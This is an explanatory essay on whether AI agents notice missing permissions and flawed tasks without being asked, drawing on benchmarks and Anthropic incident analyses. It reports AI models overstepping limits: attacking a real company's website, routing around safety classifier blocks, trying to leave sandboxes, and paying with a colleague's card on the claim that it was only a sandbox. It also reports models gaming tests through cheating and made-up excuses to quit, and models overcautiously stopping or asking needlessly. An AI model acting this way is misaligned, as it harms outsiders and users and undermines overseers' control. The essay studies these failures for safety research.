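Mythos 5's failure resembles the car-wash mistake in that getting a model to mention a condition doesn't guarantee that it will use the condition properly. Li and colleagues found that prompts for more careful reasoning raised the share of answers that mentioned the hidden constraint from about 30–50% to 84–96%. They measured this by matching words, not with their unreliable AI judge. Yet on the validated question pairs, the models got little better at telling when the constraint mattered. Mythos 5 likewise wrote far more often that its target might be real, but it was no less likely to act.

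In both settings, stating the missing fact usually worked better than encouraging the model to think, though the GitHub incident appears to be an exception. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning from 256 to 16,384 tokens and found almost no change in models' bias towards applying the constraint, although this result depends on their judge. The research model reasoned for even longer and still usually reached the wrong conclusion.

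The causes are less similar. The car-wash question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas an agent often has to gather evidence and decide which sources to trust. The question leaves a condition unstated, while the security prompts stated something false. A single question also has no earlier steps or hours of work behind it, so momentum can't explain why a model recommends walking. The model can give the short distance more weight than the need for the car without any biased reading of evidence.

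Researchers have also tested for the opposite mistake, applying constraints that aren't there, more thoroughly with single questions than with agents. Paired tests showed that some models made this mistake. The experiments on Opus 4.7 show that notices and prohibitions reduced its attacks, but they don't show whether it could tell when access was allowed. A paired test for agents would use two nearly identical exercises involving a real company's website, with the company's permission in only the first. To pass, the agent would have to look for a record of permission in both, continue after finding it in the first, and stop in the second.

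## What gets a model to apply the right skill without being asked?

A prohibition from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company's website in every re-run, but the researchers could write it only because they already knew about the website. Such an instruction relies on its writer, rather than the model, to notice the problem, so it works best for problems someone has foreseen. Training and changes to the task could do more if they led the model to notice problems by itself, including ones nobody had thought to mention.

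### How much do models depend on being asked?

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) put errors into 1,200 mathematics problems. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German, but the figure is 20% in a later sentence. Fifteen models received each faulty problem twice, once alone and once with an instruction to check for errors. The table shows how often five of the models reported the error.

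| Model | Not asked to check | Asked to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini could find most of the errors but almost never reported one unless asked. Part of this gap may come from models finding errors without reporting them, since some reasoning models identified a contradiction while thinking but left it out of their answers.

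Asking a model to check for errors could also shorten its response. When one of the easiest problems was faulty, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 2,590 tokens if the prompt didn't mention errors and 1,014 if it did. But the researchers never added the instruction to problems without errors, so they don't know how often it would make a model report an error that isn't there.

Newer models also miss many faults in users' requests. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations of films, books, news, restaurants and other products. Each request had a fault, such as requiring a minimum font size when the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. Without being told to look for faults, nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 54% to 60% of them. Two older Llama models caught about 20%. Once the recent models noticed a problem, they usually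 identified its cause, so noticing was harder. They did worst on requests that left out necessary information.

### Instructions that prompt a check

An instruction can work very well when its author knows what might go wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written description, so a model could pass only by cheating. Under the two loosest prompts, which told models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to examine the tests critically and to stop and explain if any were wrong, cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Their scores on the original, solvable tasks did not differ statistically significantly between prompts.

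The effect was much smaller in larger software projects, where a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The strict prompt also describes the fault, so its success with flawed tests is weak evidence that a model would notice a different problem, such as working in the wrong database.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a more general instruction in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which the requests were harmless but incomplete, such as transferring money or granting access to a house. One prompt said only that the model could quit. Another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. The researcher who wrote these rules knew nothing about the test, so the result is better evidence about unforeseen cases.

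The option to quit raised safety scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the rules about when to quit raised them by 0.40. Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, from 1.01 to 2.22, and quit 72% of the tasks. The Llama models barely responded to either prompt.

Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the rules, but some models lost helpfulness while others gained it. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost 0.31. Most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 without the rules, so their scores had little room to fall. The test used tasks with hidden risks, and its simulator made failures more likely, so the results don't measure how often the same rules would make a model abandon safe, routine work.

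Other general instructions have helped less. Once Li and colleagues scored questions like the car-wash one in pairs, asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering barely helped them tell when a hidden constraint applied.

Instructions can also lose their effect during a long task. Reminders of scope given to Mythos 5 stopped working within a few turns, so a statement of scope at the start of a run lasting many hours may need repeating before each risky step.

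Software can run a check at every step without relying on the model to start it. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a separate classifier examines each proposed action and gives the agent a reason when it blocks one. Anthropic ran this classifier on the records of three of its security incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests this is because the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions to allow intended exercise activity.

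In a few re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions by another route. A block can therefore prevent harm without changing what the model is trying to do. The classifier also has to recognise the danger, so it too can miss a problem nobody foresaw.

### The cost of more questions

An agent that is unsure of its instructions can ask the user, but encouraging it to ask more can waste the user's time. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn ordinary questions into database queries. When the researchers told an agent to ask two clarifying questions, most of its questions were about real ambiguities. When they told it to ask ten, it asked an average of 4.8 useful questions and about as many that were wasted, either on unimportant details (2.9) or on things the user couldn't answer (1.8).

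Agents that decided for themselves how many questions to ask often stopped before they had resolved every ambiguity. Requiring a fixed number of questions doesn't solve this, because some requests are clear and others have several gaps.

Getting answers to their questions also helps agents with some gaps in a request more than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how agents would perform if they received the information they asked for. Task completion rose by 15.4 percentage points when the original request left the goal unclear, but by only 1.2 points when it left a constraint unclear. In the second case, compliance with the constraints rose by 4.5 points. These estimates don't come from complete conversations, but they suggest that asking questions helps an agent recover a missing goal more than it helps the agent avoid breaking a rule.

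### A way to end the task

Models may continue because the task gives them no acceptable way to stop. Anthropic gave the research model the option to end its broken task without penalty if it had a valid reason. The model always took this option soon after losing its target, but only 40% of the time once it was debating whether the internet was real.

The early result suggests that the model had previously kept working because of pressure to finish, since stopping meant failing the exercise. By the later point, it had found another possible route to the hidden item, so it had more to lose by stopping.

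Letting a model declare a task broken doesn't correct its judgement, though. A model that wrongly identifies a target as legitimate has no reason to use that option. Mythos 5 had a plan that seemed to be working, so the same offer might have affected it less.

*ImpossibleBench*, which provides evidence from other developers' models, instructed models to request human help if they found an error in the task. A request ended the run immediately. The instruction reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

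Without that exit, letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Models may have cheated more because they kept failing, but resubmission also gave them more chances to make a cheat work.

Models need to be told when to use an exit. When Bonagiri and colleagues said only that quitting was allowed, GPT-5 quit one of the 144 tasks. In the other two experiments, models were told when to use the exit, and Anthropic also promised no penalty for using it. Testing the explanation and the promise separately would show which matters more.

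Making it easy to stop could also encourage models to give up on difficult work. Anthropic examined training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a rule or instruction. In 18.6% of them, the model had made up an excuse to give up. Requiring a valid reason for stopping may discourage this if someone checks it.

### Training models to stop or ask

Training could teach a model when to ask clarifying questions, so that users don't have to remind it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. They instead used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first encourages useful questions by measuring how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second teaches the model when to ask, and depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

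An agent trained by another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask for 83.95% of vague and complete instructions combined. If half of the instructions were vague, it would have asked needlessly about 18% of the complete ones. That is a much better balance than asking every time, but the researchers had labelled the instructions as vague or complete in advance, and real users' requests don't have such labels.

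Anthropic has tried training models to accept that they can't finish a task. Its "alignment environments" include ordinary tasks that Anthropic made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, such as a boundary the model shouldn't cross. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

To test the effect, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same midpoint. It ran both through simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and an AI grader scored them from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

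| Version of Mythos 5 | Median score | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|
| At the shared midpoint | 6 | 5.2 |
| After training with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |
| As released | 4 | 4.1 |

Both versions started from the same point, so comparing them gives better evidence that the training caused the difference than comparing different models would. But the released version had also been penalized for asking unnecessary questions. If the other version wasn't, that penalty could explain part of the difference.

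Anthropic had an early set of these environments before it released Mythos 5 but chose not to use them. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. It now believes that the environments weren't particularly responsible for the laziness and that leaving them out was a mistake. A developer that relies on users' impressions is likely to correct needless questions sooner than reckless behaviour, because the questions annoy users every day, while reckless behaviour may not appear until an unusual task provokes it.

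Training can also give a model reasons to assume its surroundings are fake. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying a website or program was simulated. In one case it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". The systems in these episodes really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume this when unsure. The behaviour became less common during training, and Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

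### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built simulations of the security exercises and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as publishing a harmful package or breaking into an outsider's system. It also gave models ordinary technical tasks that they couldn't complete without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

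| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. In the security exercise, though, they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so those results look more like a recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. The sandbox test, where the newest models rarely or never tried to get out, provides better evidence of a trend.

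The rates in the security exercise are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. An AI auditor adapted the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in practice. The scenes were also simulated, so a model that called them fake was right, and its harmful actions are weaker evidence of how it would treat real people.

The biased-reasoning scores don't closely match rates of harmful behaviour either. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had worse average scores than Mythos 5 but did severe harm far less often. Anthropic's comparison of the two training versions measured biased reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the alignment environments would reduce harmful actions.

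Some evidence also suggests that bad training tasks can make behaviour worse. Anthropic simulated part of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs.

Later results need the same caution. Help Net Security reported less sandbox-breaking behaviour in Mythos 5.2, but that model often identifies situations as possible tests, so the reduction may not carry over to real use.

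### Testing the unprompted check

Before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic's system card rated its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the later security exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The earlier tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulation and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

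A better test would measure whether a model checks without being asked, whether it can check when asked, and whether it continues when nothing is wrong. Some tests of agents already cover part of this. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to ask for help when they need it. *LHAW* (2026) flags repeated questions and questions whose answers are already in the task.

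Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of tasks in which an agent should use a company's system only if the files record the company's permission. The files record it in only one version of each pair. The researchers run both versions with instructions that don't mention permission, then again with an instruction to check for it. The table gives invented results for two models. Selectivity here is the first rate minus the second.

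| Invented model | Instruction | Stops without permission | Stops with permission | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10% | 2% | 0.08 |
| A | Check permission | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| B | None | 60% | 5% | 0.55 |
| B | Check permission | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |

A test that always gave the instruction and included only tasks without permission would score both models at 90%, even though the full results are quite different. Model A has the skill to tell the two versions apart but rarely uses it unless asked. Model B does better without the instruction, because the instruction makes it stop too often.

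The best choice also depends on how common the problem is. If permission is missing in 50 of 1,000 real tasks, model B with the instruction would correctly stop in 45 of them but needlessly stop in 570 of the other 950. Without the instruction, it would correctly stop in 30 and needlessly stop in about 48. The instruction would be worth using only if preventing 15 more unauthorised actions justified about 520 more needless stops.

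Researchers could then add mixed signals, such as a genuine-looking certificate alongside a suspiciously fast reply. If the whole test is simulated, it would be unfair to score the model on whether it calls the system real. Researchers could instead record whether the model looks for permission before acting, which is the right thing to do either way.

To test whether training works on unforeseen problems, researchers would have to leave whole kinds of problem out of the training. They might train an agent to notice when it lacks permission, then test whether it notices that it is using an outdated file or the wrong customer's account. Anthropic's experiment is some evidence that training can carry over like this, because rewarding models for accepting impossible tasks also reduced biased reasoning in scenarios about publishing harmful software. But Anthropic wrote those scenarios after the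 incidents, so they test for a kind of failure it already knew about. It has since made its simulated exercises a standard part of testing before release, and future models may improve on them without getting better at noticing new problems.
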